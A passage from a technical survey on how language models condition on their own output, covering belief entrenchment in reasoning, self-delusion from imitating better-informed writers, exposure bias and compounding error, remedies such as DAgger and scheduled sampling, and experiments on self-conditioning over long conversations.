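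Falck and colleagues call the failures "introspective hallucinations", because the model's average prediction changes when the only new input is its own output. They also point out a less interesting cause of failure on long runs. A model with a 1 percent chance of lapsing at each step has a 63 percent chance of lapsing at least once in 100 steps.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test in conditions closer to ordinary use. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, leaving its earlier answers in the input. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. They note that a level average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

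The runs often levelled off on a wrong answer. On a set of common-sense questions, the answer that the runs favoured was correct 50 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent when the model answered just once. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked for a list of answers and showed a varied example. When Kim and colleagues began each run with five answers that the model had given independently, most of the drift disappeared and accuracy returned to 78 percent. In the urn analogy, this is like starting with more balls, so that each new draw changes the proportions less.

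How a model would behave in such a loop depends on how strongly it reacts to each new item. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly follow Bayesian updating on coin flips, and that most of their errors come from biased starting beliefs. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) later compared models with Laplace's rule and found errors in the updating too. It tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, giving them 100 flips one at a time. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 1/2, while those of the larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

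Those flips came from outside the models, so the models that overshot were only overconfident about a real coin. If such a model conditioned on its own flips, each flip would shift its predictions more than a draw does in the Pólya urn, and its runs would tend towards all heads or all tails.

Strong outside evidence can still change a settled belief. For *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama 3.2 model a thousand random numbers centred on 300, then switched to numbers centred on 700. The centre of the model's predictions moved quickly to 700, but their spread widened at the switch and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal.

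### Reasoning towards the opening view

A chain of thought usually brings in no new observations. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had models reason about future events, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model rated the belief expressed at each stage of the reasoning from 0 to 1. The researchers then checked whether the starting rating predicted the direction of later changes. A coherent reasoner's starting rating shouldn't predict this, because anyone who can foresee becoming more confident should already be more confident.

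In 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, reasoning that began more in favour of a claim tended to move further in favour. The effect per step was small, as a starting rating 10 points higher went with an extra rise of about 0.4 points in forecasting and 1 point on contested opinions. Noise in the ratings is unlikely to explain this, because a starting rating that was too high by chance would tend to be followed by a fall.

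He et al. call the pattern belief entrenchment. A Pólya urn would score zero on their measure because, although its runs get stuck, the current share doesn't predict which way it will change next. The models in this experiment got stuck too, but their changes were predictable. Continuation could explain this, since people who write an argument often start with a leaning and then build a case for it, and a model that predicts such writing would do the same.

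The forecasting results count against the more charitable reading, that the models begin too cautiously and careful reasoning rightly makes them firmer. Set-ups with a score near zero did slightly better than answering 50 percent every time, while those with a score of 0.04 did worse. This is a correlation across set-ups, though it persisted after controls for factors such as the model and the prompt. The researchers did not find it for the decisions on papers, where the "right" answer was a committee's choice. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, instead of one model reasoning alone, the score never differed significantly from zero.

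### Mistakes as evidence about the writer

A mistake in a text is evidence about its writer. Suppose 90 percent of writers are careful and make errors in 2 percent of their sentences, while the other 10 percent are careless and make errors in 30 percent. Before reading any of the text, the best forecast of its error rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 4.8 percent.

If the first sentence contains an error, the chance that the writer is careless rises, by Bayes' rule, to 0.03 / 0.048, or 62.5 percent. The predicted chance of an error in the next sentence is then 0.375 × 0.02 + 0.625 × 0.30, or 19.5 percent.

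| Text so far | Chance that the writer is careless | Forecast error rate for the next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 4.8% |
| One error | 62.5% | 19.5% |
| Two errors | 96.2% | 28.9% |
| One error, then eight correct sentences | 10.1% | 4.8% |

This is exactly right as a prediction of human writing. A model that generates text from it will be about four times as likely to make an error after it has made one, and will need eight correct sentences to return to its original error rate. It may make the second error even when it could have written the correct sentence, because its task is to predict what this writer would put next.

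Because of the martingale property, this inference doesn't change the model's average error rate as its text gets longer. Across all its texts, the model makes an error in 4.8 percent of first sentences, and the rate is the same for the second sentence and the hundredth. The errors do cluster, with about one text in ten ending up with an error rate near 30 percent and the rest staying near 2 percent. If a model's average error rate rises as its text gets longer, this inference by a perfect predictor can't be the whole cause.

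The average can rise if the model makes errors that its training texts would not contain, for instance because it lacks information their writers had. The model treats each of these errors as evidence that the writer is careless, so it adds a careless writer's errors to its own. This is the same self-delusion as in the bandit example, except that the hidden variable is the quality of the writer.

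### Imitating people who know more or less

In 2021, the AI researcher Leo Gao argued that a related problem, miscalibration, arises in behaviour cloning whenever the human demonstrators have more or less knowledge than the model. A miscalibrated model's confidence does not match its accuracy. Behaviour cloning trains a model to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, and next-token training on human text is a very large-scale example.

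Take a support agent who can see each customer's account and asks which plan they have in only one call out of twenty. A model trained on the transcripts, but without access to the accounts, will also ask in one call out of twenty. In the other nineteen, it has to produce an answer that a person who had seen the account would give. Gao's argument rests on a standard identity:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) × P(h)

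Here x is the text, h is the information the demonstrator had and the model lacks, and Σ sums over all possible values of h. Drawing a text from the left-hand side gives the same results as guessing h at random, according to its probability, and then writing as if the guess were known to be true. The model doesn't need to carry out these two steps for its behaviour to match them.

In the example of the three authors, the probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent are perfectly calibrated. The miscalibration is in the text, which contains just one name, without a hedge, because the informed writers had no reason to include one.

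A model that has more information than the demonstrators makes the opposite error. It collects information it doesn't need and then doesn't use it, so its decisions are no better than theirs. Gao considered this less dangerous, although it could lead people to underestimate the model. The same model can make both errors, on different subjects.

Imitation can mislead a model even when the people it imitates have no hidden information. Suppose people can pay a small fee to use a calculator. A model trained to imitate them will use it only as often as they do, even if it sees exactly the same problem and is worse at mental arithmetic.

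Developers could, in principle, put everything the demonstrators knew into the model's input. Gao thought this impractical because people leave so much of what they rely on unstated, and nothing in the model's output shows when something is missing. Reinforcement learning encourages calibration because an overconfident or underconfident model gets less reward. But a flawed reward can teach a model to exploit the flaw, and Gao hoped for a method that would correct the calibration while leaving most other behaviour unchanged.

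An experiment in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) bears on part of the argument. It compared two versions of the model Gemma-2 9B that recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. One was trained on the flight the user preferred, though the available evidence often could not settle which flight that was. The other was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant that saw only the evidence the model saw.

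The first version agreed with the Bayesian assistant 69 percent of the time, and the second 84 percent. The second also tracked the assistant's uncertainty better, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the first. Teachers who know no more than the model seem better at teaching it to handle uncertainty.

The models did not have to build on their own recommendations, so the experiment doesn't test what happens after a guess. With unlimited training data, both versions should also learn to favour the same flights, since the true answers would average out to the Bayesian's probabilities. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore show a practical advantage when training is limited, whereas Gao's problem would remain with any amount of data.

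### Repetition

The simplest case of a model continuing its own line is a loop in which it repeats the same sentence. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) showed that GPT-2 often got stuck on a phrase under greedy decoding or beam search, and that each repetition made the next one more probable. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu et al., 2022) found that the probability of repeating a sentence grew with the number of earlier repetitions, and that the effect was stronger for sentences that were more probable at the start.

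Continuing a repetition is partly sound prediction. Few texts contain the same sentence three times in a row, but those that do are often song lyrics, computer logs or spam, in which a fourth is quite likely. When a model first repeats a sentence by accident, the repetition is evidence that the text is one of these, even if it isn't, much as an error is evidence of a careless writer.

The decoding method also affects whether a model stays in a loop. Suppose that after each repetition the chance of another is 60 percent. Ordinary sampling will leave the loop within five steps 92 percent of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely option, so it never leaves. A greedy loop is therefore not a correct sample of human text, even if the model's probabilities are all correct.

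*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) identifies a mechanism that could contribute to this. Some components of a transformer find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. This is useful for names and technical terms, but it works just as well on a sentence the model has repeated by accident.

Repetition does not always keep reinforcing itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the model had every opportunity to copy its last answer, but the average probabilities settled instead of climbing towards certainty. Individual runs may still have kept repeating one answer, since an average can hide that.

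### Whether this is a flaw

Arguably, nothing has gone wrong in most of these cases. Developers trained these models to predict text, and a model that stays consistent after "Maxwell" predicts text better than one that doesn't. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models violate the martingale property, but similarly argue that the violations should count only to the extent that they make predictions worse.

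By that standard, a model's predictions can be very close to ideal. After 256 yes-or-no observations, two Qwen2.5 models came within 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction of the ideal Bayesian rule, with a small adjustment to keep every probability above zero. For comparison, a fair coin flip carries one bit of information.

The objection is right about prediction, but Chlon and colleagues scored predictions of data that came from outside the model. A good score on that test doesn't show that a name the model sampled itself is safe to rely on.

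The flaw appears when someone relies on the text for an answer or a decision. Suppose an editor wants to write to the paper's author, and reaching the right person would do as much good as reaching the wrong one would do harm. If an informed writer wrote the text, the editor should write to the person it names. If the model wrote the same words, the name has only a 40% chance of being right, so the expected value of writing is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 times the benefit of reaching the right person, and the editor would do better to look up the name first.

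The editor can still see the model's uncertainty by asking the question in separate conversations. In a hundred of them, the model would name Maxwell about 40 times, Lindqvist 35 and Okafor 25. If the editor instead asks a second time in the same conversation, the reply will agree with the first one about 98 percent of the time, which the editor could mistake for confirmation.

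## Exposure bias and compounding errors

A perfect predictor of human writing, sampled at temperature 1, only produces prefixes that people might have written. Real models are less accurate, so they eventually have to continue from prefixes unlike any they saw under teacher forcing. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and the growth in mistakes that can follow is called compounding error.

An exact definition needs a measure of how wrong a single prediction is. Suppose people continue a prefix with token w with probability P(w | prefix), and the model gives that token probability Q(w | prefix). The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

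D(prefix) = Σ P(w | prefix) × ln [P(w | prefix) / Q(w | prefix)]

where Σ adds up all the tokens in the vocabulary. D is the extra training penalty that the model incurs, on average, because its probabilities differ from the human ones. If people write "Edinburgh" 70 percent of the time and "Glasgow" otherwise, and the model gives each 50 percent, D is 0.08. If the model matches the human rates, D is zero.

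Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, add up the average value of D over a text in two ways:

L(human) = Σ E[D(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)], where people wrote x₁, …, xₜ₋₁

L(model) = Σ E[D(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)], where the model wrote x₁, …, xₜ₋₁

E is the average over prefixes, and Σ now sums over positions in the text. Teacher forcing reduces L(human), but L(model) describes the text users receive. Exposure bias makes L(model) larger than L(human).

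### The quadratic bound

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato et al., 2015) introduced the term "exposure bias", but researchers in imitation learning already knew about the problem. For example, suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a good driver who stays in the middle of the lane. The recordings never show how to get back from the edge, so if the car drifts to one side, it has nothing to imitate and may drift further.

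Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their result as

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T² × ε

J is the expected total cost of a task with T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. ε is the average rate at which the learner departs from the expert's action in situations the expert would have reached. The learner has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can raise the cost of up to T steps, so the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most T² × ε. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the extra cost would be at most T × ε.

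Errors can grow this way. Suppose a model has to write a string of alternating zeros and ones, and it repeats the previous bit by mistake once in a thousand times. After one slip, every bit is wrong until a second slip restores the correct pattern. In a string of 100 bits, the expected number of wrong bits is 4.7, whereas it would be 0.1 if each slip made only one bit wrong. In a string of 1,000 bits it is 284, so ten times the length produces 60 times as many wrong bits. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen with the same arithmetic to show that the T² in the bound can't be improved.

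The car and the bit-writing model fail for different reasons. The car steers worse once it has left the middle of the lane, which is exposure bias. The bit-writing model predicts just as well after a mistake as before, and it correctly continues a string that is already wrong, like a model that stays consistent with "Maxwell". The bound covers both cases, so compounding error alone does not show that a model has exposure bias.

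### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), puts the learner's own situations into the training data:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first learner on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task. In early rounds the expert may take over some of the steps, because a poor learner would otherwise end up in situations that a better one never reaches.
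3. The expert states what they would have done in each situation that came up.
4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new learner on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the learner that does best in a final test.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T, DAgger guarantees an extra cost of at most about u × T × ε, plus a constant. ε is the error of the best single learner on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A driver can steer back to the middle of the lane within seconds, so u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But if the expert can't undo the damage, u can be as large as T, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than the original one. In the string of bits, an expert who took over after a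 slip would go on alternating.

DAgger did better than earlier methods at a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.* Using it for text requires an expert who can continue anything the learner writes. A corpus can't serve as this expert, because it doesn't show how a text would have continued after a different word.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to manage without such an expert. At each position in a training text, the software flips a weighted coin. With probability q the model reads the true previous token, and otherwise it reads one that it has just generated. The developers lower q as training proceeds, because a new model's tokens are close to random. One of their schedules is

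q = k / (k + exp(i / k))

where i counts the training steps so far and k sets the pace. With k = 1,000, q is still 0.98 after 3,000 steps and reaches 0.5 after about 6,900.

The method raised the BLEU-4 score of a model's photo captions from 28.8 to 30.6. BLEU-4 measures overlap with human captions in runs of up to four words. Using random words from the dictionary in place of the model's own tokens also raised the score, to 29.2, so part of the gain may have come from training the model on faulty prefixes of any kind. When the model received only its own tokens as input throughout training, the score fell to 11.2.

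Ferenc Huszár objected in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) that scheduled sampling trains a model towards the wrong distribution. This happens because the algorithm, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes it, can put the model's tokens in the prefix but still uses the next token of the original text as the target.

Suppose half of all training texts read "New York" and the other half "Los Angeles". The model may generate "New" while training on a "Los Angeles" text, where the target for the next word is still "Angeles". If the model always reads its own tokens during training, the target after "New" is "York" half the time and "Angeles" half the time, so it learns to give each a probability of 50 percent. Half of the texts it generates will then read "New Angeles" or "Los York". If it reads its own tokens only half the time (q fixed at 0.5), a quarter of them will.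 More data would not help, because these probabilities are optimal under the training objective. In DAgger, the expert would have given "York" as the target after the model generated "New".

The problem is smaller when the input leaves little choice about the output. Bengio and colleagues also trained a model to work out the grammatical structure of sentences, most of which have only one correct analysis. Scheduled sampling raised its accuracy score from 86.5 to 88.1. Training only on the model's own tokens failed again, and the model often produced invalid structures. Bengio and colleagues' explanation, that a model can't learn the task from its own early output, fits this failure better than Huszár's objection does.

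### LeCun's argument

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that errors doom autoregressive models on long outputs. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, restate the argument in order to dispute it. If each token is wrong with probability e, and one wrong token ruins the text, then a text of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1 percent, 37 percent of 100-token texts are correct, but only 0.7 percent of 500-token texts.

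The same formula gives a model's horizon, the length it can reach before its chance of success drops to some chosen level s. Writing p for 1 − e and solving pⁿ = s gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Error rate per token | Length at which 90% of texts are still correct | Length at which 50% are still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 105 | 693 |
| 0.01% | 1,054 | 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. By this formula, a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer and gets 90% of its answers right can make no more than about one error per 95,000 tokens. Either such models are that accurate, or some of their errors don't make the final answer wrong.

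The formula in LeCun's argument doesn't depend on exposure bias, although people often cite the two together. Every prefix before the first error is correct, so the chance of a flawless text depends only on how well the model predicts from correct prefixes. Exposure bias affects what happens after the first error, when LeCun already counts the text as lost.

### Independent errors and no recovery

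The formula makes two assumptions: errors are independent of each other, and the model never recovers from one.

If errors cluster, more texts contain no errors. In the earlier example of careful and careless writers, the average error rate was 4.8 percent per sentence. If errors were independent, 8.5 percent of 50-sentence texts would contain none. But 90 percent of the texts came from careful writers, whose rate was 2 percent, so 33 percent of texts actually contain none.

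Arbuzov and colleagues object that the formula treats all tokens alike. They divide the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and the rest, which grammar and the preceding text largely determine. This gives two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They expect e_non to approach zero as the text grows. But concentrating the errors in a few tokens doesn't help by itself. Suppose a 100-token text has ten key tokens, each with a 10 percent chance of error, and no errors elsewhere. The average error rate is still 1 percent, and the chance of an error in a longer text depends on how many more key tokens it contains.

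| Length | Every token has a 1% error rate | Key tokens grow in proportion to length | Key tokens grow with the square root of length | Always ten key tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 500 tokens | 0.7% | 0.5% | 9% | 35% |

The case against exponential decay therefore depends on the hypothesis that key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer. This is plausible for an essay that elaborates one claim, but less so for a long calculation in which every line matters. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark.

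Their formula also keeps the assumption that a model can't recover from an error, so a single wrong key token still ruins the text. They mention that models often correct themselves partway through, but the formula has no term for this. Adding one changes the result a great deal. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a 5 percent chance per token of getting back on track. In the long run it is on track 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or 83 percent, of the time. This figure is the same at 500 tokens and at 50,000, whereas LeCun's formula gives 0.7 percent at 500.

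Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives exponential decay without assuming that errors are independent. A text counts as acceptable if it stays within some distance of a reference answer, and the measure of distance can ignore paraphrases. Majumdar then shows that the chance of an acceptable text of L tokens is at most

γ × exp(−ε × L)

where γ is never more than 1 and falls as earlier errors use up the tolerance. The proof needs a minimum risk: as long as the text is still acceptable, each new token has at least a probability ε of being bad enough to spoil it. It also needs the assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

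Majumdar's conclusion follows from the assumptions, but Arbuzov and colleagues deny that there is a minimum risk, since they expect most tokens to become almost certain. The second assumption is doubtful for a reasoning model that checks its work, because such a model can notice a mistake and withdraw it.

Majumdar also argues that code withstands errors better than poetry, because a token in code depends mostly on its neighbours, whereas rhyme and mood connect distant lines. The mathematics supports this only weakly, because the result for code, that γ shrinks no faster than exponentially, holds for any kind of text. A more useful result is that a checker slows the decline by finding and repairing deviations. Programmers have such checkers for unfinished code, but there is no equivalent test for an unfinished poem.

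### How large the effect is in text

Researchers have disagreed about whether exposure bias matters much for language models. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Neural Language Generation* (He et al., 2019) reported that models can recover from errors by themselves, which would keep the errors from compounding. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) linked exposure bias to hallucinated translations. The two findings are compatible, since a stray word does less harm in a story than in a translation, which has to match its source. Arora and colleagues complained that the debate lacked a formal definition of exposure bias, and that Wang and Sennrich had not tied the hallucinations to it directly.

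Their own measure, excess accumulated error, is the percentage by which a model's total error on its own prefixes exceeds its total error on human ones:

Excess = 100 × [L(model) − L(human)] / L(human)

If a model's accumulated error is 20 on human-written prefixes and 26 on prefixes the model generated, the excess is 30 percent. Without exposure bias, the excess would be zero.

Arora and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 model the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it continue them, up to a total of 512 tokens each. The true probabilities of human text are unknown, so they used a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia to approximate them.

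| Decoding method | Excess accumulated error | Share of four-token sequences that were repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

They describe total error as growing nearly quadratically, which refers to the shape of the curve. The amounts are small compared with the worst case. Under the quadratic bound, the excess could reach 49,900 percent for a 500-token text.

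Surprisingly, the excess error was lower at a higher temperature, even though a higher temperature produces more unlikely tokens, which could make the prefixes stranger. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness keeps the model away from repetitive text it would otherwise drift into. If so, much of the excess in this experiment came from loops rather than chance errors. Loops also have other causes, including the tendency to continue a repetition once it has begun.

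Perplexity, the standard score for language models, doesn't reveal the problem because it depends only on predictions from human-written prefixes. In the same experiment, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on human-written prefixes but only 0.40 with the average error on prefixes the model generated.

More recent values come from distillation, in which developers train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher replaces the human writer in the formula. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the excess for students that answer questions about images. For students trained only on fixed answers, it rose quickly and then settled at around 30 percent. At a constant 30 percent excess, total error grows linearly with length rather than quadratically, at 1.3 times the rate without exposure bias. The paper's own method,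 which also trains the student on what the teacher would predict after tokens that the student sampled, kept the excess between −10 and 10 percent.

*DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the excess without using any student-written text, by training the student to match the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final predictions. A model can therefore become more robust to its own output without training on it.

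Each of these percentages is a ratio, so a very good model and a poor one can both have an excess of 30 percent while differing greatly in how much error that represents. The teacher's predictions may also be unreliable on student-written text. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) tested two large teachers, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, with a much smaller student. As the reasoning got longer, the teachers' predictions on the student's text moved further from their predictions on their own text. The teacher therefore has an exposure problem too, and it is worst on long student-written prefixes, where the measure relies most on the teacher.

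Further training on the same objective may not help. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) tested a model that generates streams of market messages and measured how far they diverged from real ones over 500 messages. More next-token training left the build-up of divergence about the same (4 percent higher, within the margin of error). Training with feedback from a critic that scored whole sequences cut it by 26 percent.

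### Audio and images

The effect is easier to see outside text. Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025), in *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, trained models to turn noisy speech into clean speech, one step at a time, and measured how many words a speech recognizer got wrong in the output. With one type of audio token, the error rate was 18.3 percent when the model used the true earlier tokens and 37.5 percent when it used its own. Turning off teacher forcing for the last five rounds of training lowered the 37.5 percent to 24.0 percent.

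The first gap somewhat overstates exposure bias, because the true earlier tokens also contain information about the clean recording that the model's own tokens lack. But the extra training closed 70 percent of the gap without supplying that information at generation time, so unfamiliar prefixes probably caused most of the gap. The extra training also avoided both problems with scheduled sampling, because the model was already competent and the noisy recording largely determined the correct output.

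Della Libera and colleagues think audio is more vulnerable because the model predicts several tokens at once. If each of four tokens had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, 19 percent of the steps would contain at least one error. When the model used a type of audio token that needs only one per step, reading its own output raised its error rate much less, from 20.8 to 27.7 percent.

In *RAE-AR*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator whose tokens are lists of 768 numbers. A text model always writes a valid token, even if it is the wrong one, but a list of numbers can be slightly off in every position. Yu and colleagues added random noise to the true tokens during training so that the model learned to continue from imperfect ones. This reduced the distance between generated and real images, on a standard measure, from 34.1 to 6.8 for one kind of token and from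 67.6 to 22.6 for another. The images also became less varied.

A lower training loss does not guarantee better images. They also tried rescaling the tokens, which made them easier to predict and lowered the loss for all three kinds of token tested, but the generated images got worse for two of the three.

Generating text in a different order does not remove the mismatch either. *MemDLM* (2026) measured a diffusion language model's loss both on true text with some tokens hidden and on the model's own half-finished text. The loss on its own text was substantially higher by the end of generation.

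### When teacher forcing teaches a shortcut

Teacher forcing can also do harm before a model has read any of its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this with a route-finding puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, along with the starting point at the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the route.

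Suppose there are five arms, each four steps long. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to trace the path back from the goal to find the right arm. After that, only one connection leads onwards at each step. During training the model reads the true first step before it predicts the second, so it can get the last three steps right by looking up the next connection.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models learn this shortcut and then fail to learn the first step. Once the shortcut solves the later steps, those steps no longer train the model to trace the path. The first step alone provides too weak a training signal, so the model picks an arm at random and is right one time in five. Its accuracy per step under teacher forcing is still 80 percent, because it always gets the other three steps right.

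When such a model picks the wrong arm, it follows that arm correctly and ends in the wrong place. This looks like entrenchment, but it happens because the model never learned to pick the right arm, not because of a false inference or an unfamiliar prefix. Training the model to recover from its own mistakes would therefore not help. Writing the route backwards from the goal does help, because each step is then a simple lookup.

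For any distribution over sequences, some next-token predictor matches it exactly. This failure is consistent with that, because such a predictor exists for the puzzle but training with teacher forcing didn't produce it.

### Why a perfect predictor can still be deluded

Exposure bias shrinks as a model's predictions approach those of the people it imitates. If the two agree after every prefix, D is always zero, so L(human) and L(model) are both zero and no error can compound.

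This improvement does not remove self-delusion, which arises because the writers had information that is missing from the text. Even a perfect predictor that has picked "Maxwell" at random continues as if an informed writer had chosen the name.

The two problems can also occur together. In the prize-or-frog game, if a perfect imitator of the expert finds a frog, it has to continue from an unfamiliar history even though it made no earlier prediction error. More records of the expert's games would not help.

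Giving a model the missing fact removes the cause of self-delusion but not the cause of exposure bias. If the model has already written several garbled sentences, they are still unlike its training data after it learns the fact, and its next predictions may still be worse as a result.

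## Past mistakes in a conversation and the rate of new ones

A model's error rate may rise during a long conversation because its past mistakes lead to new ones. It can also rise because models process long inputs less reliably, even when everything in them is correct. The number of wrong answers can grow even without new mistakes, because a model can carry one old error forward. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a test that separates these effects. They call the effect of past mistakes on new ones self-conditioning.

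### A running sum

The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user gives one word, and the model has to look up the word's number, add it to the total so far and report the new total. The model needs no outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in the prompt, and no plan, because the user chooses the words.

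Suppose "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, so the correct running totals are 88, 57 and −7. The model mistakenly reports 67 at the second turn, then 3 at the third. The third total is still wrong, but the model has added −64 correctly, so the main measure, turn accuracy, counts that turn as correct. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the total changes by the right amount from the previous turn, whether or not the previous total was right.

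Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of several sizes without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but turn accuracy fell as the conversations went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. The models stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. The errors came from combining these steps while keeping a total.

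### Rewriting the history

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and varied the share that were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn must come from the length of the input. Any further loss as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the mistakes.

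Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a perfect history, and it dropped further with each increase in the error rate. Larger models were less affected by length, and three very large ones, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no mistakes. But even these models became less accurate as the proportion of mistakes in the history rose.

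This result helps to choose between the explanations for entrenchment. The input contains the dictionary and all the words, so there is no hidden fact about the task for the model to be deluded about. Exposure bias could play a part, since a long list of wrong sums is an unusual input, but better predictors should suffer less from it. Continuation fits the result more easily, since a page of wrong sums looks like the work of a careless writer, who is likely to make more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model tries to produce the most likely continuation of its input, and that larger models are better at this.

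### Why reasoning models escaped

Qwen3 models can also reason before they answer, in a mode that their developers trained with reinforcement learning. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever text it is given. The model's reasoning may also start afresh each turn, because the software deletes the old reasoning before the next turn begins. When the researchers read the model's reasoning, they found no references to the earlier answers.

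The experiment doesn't show which reason is right. Gemma3 models that reasoned only because they were prompted to were still affected by past mistakes, but their old reasoning had to stay in the conversation because they stopped reasoning without it. So they differed from the Qwen3 models both in their training and in whether their old reasoning was kept. A fairer comparison would keep the old reasoning for a model trained by reinforcement learning.

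The scoring is also puzzling. A model that ignores its earlier answers has to add up all the words again, which gives −7 in the example, but the definition of turn accuracy counts only 3 as correct after a wrong total of 67. Either this test was scored differently, or the models relied on the previous total more than their reasoning suggests. The models that answered directly probably didn't lose marks for correcting old totals, because even the large ones could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once without writing out the steps.

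Asking models to check their own work did not solve the problem. One test prompted them to verify the previous total before each answer and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up their context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

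Deleting old turns worked better. Gemma3 12B became more accurate as the researchers kept fewer recent turns in its input, although some of that gain may have come from the shorter input. The remedy suits a running sum because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns, but deleting older turns won't correct that total if it is wrong.

In a follow-up with a similar set-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a series of records without reasoning and number each one. Without interference, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the number in one of its answers by ten, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. When Serval put a reminder of the true number before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

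Measured by turn accuracy, the model made no errors after the change, since it kept adding one. It carried an old error forward, as with the inverted string of zeros and ones, but its rate of new errors did not rise. In the same task the model also had to copy codes and add pairs of numbers. Its error rate on these showed no clear rise over 400 steps, even though it was reading back its own real mistakes. But it made fewer than one such mistake per hundred steps, so its history contained very few of them.

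No one seems to have published a rerun of the error-injection test on the frontier models of late 2026, so it is unknown how much errors in the history would affect their performance on this task.

### Agents that repeat themselves

An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, for example by using tools or acting in a simulated world. To see whether agents self-condition, Sinha and colleagues went through another group's annotated records of failed attempts on three benchmarks. They looked for failures in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake or misjudged its progress because of something it had written.

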